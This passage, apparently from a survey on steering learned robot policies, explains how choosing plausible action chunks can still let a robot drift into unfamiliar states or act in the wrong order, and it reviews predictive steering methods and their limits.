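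### From a plausible action to an unfamiliar state

Even if a sampler returned only actions that a demonstrator might have taken, steering could still lead the robot somewhere new. The sampler conditions each chunk on the current observation and does not check where a series of chunks will end. Suppose demonstrated chunks typically end within about 1 cm of the middle of a path, and steering always selects one that ends 1 cm to the left. Each choice is plausible, since about one random chunk in six goes at least that far left. But if the policy does not correct the drift, the arm is 10 cm off the path after ten chunks, compared with typically about 3 cm for random choices. For the same reason, a constant offset harmed π0 more than random noise of similar size.

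The order of actions can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained their kitchen policy on two tasks together, putting a bowl in a microwave and putting it in a sink. Steering could then select a demonstrated movement too early, such as placing the bowl in the microwave before the robot had opened the door.

Constraining a chunk of actions does not guarantee that the robot will execute it safely. Chen and colleagues point out that the robot may not follow its planned waypoints exactly, so it can violate a constraint that the plan satisfies. If the policy cannot generate a safe way to continue the task, searching over its noise inputs will not find one, and the robot needs a separate fallback.

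A more direct approach is to steer the policy using predictions of the states its actions will lead to. *PPGuide* (2026) describes an earlier method, Latent Policy Barrier, that predicts future out-of-distribution observations and steers the policy away from them. This method is meant to keep the robot near the demonstrated states, whereas most guidance is meant to reach a user's target or enforce a safety limit. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *VLS* that such methods depend on accurate predictions and can be slow. As with latent safety filters, the predictions may be least accurate in the states they are supposed to detect.
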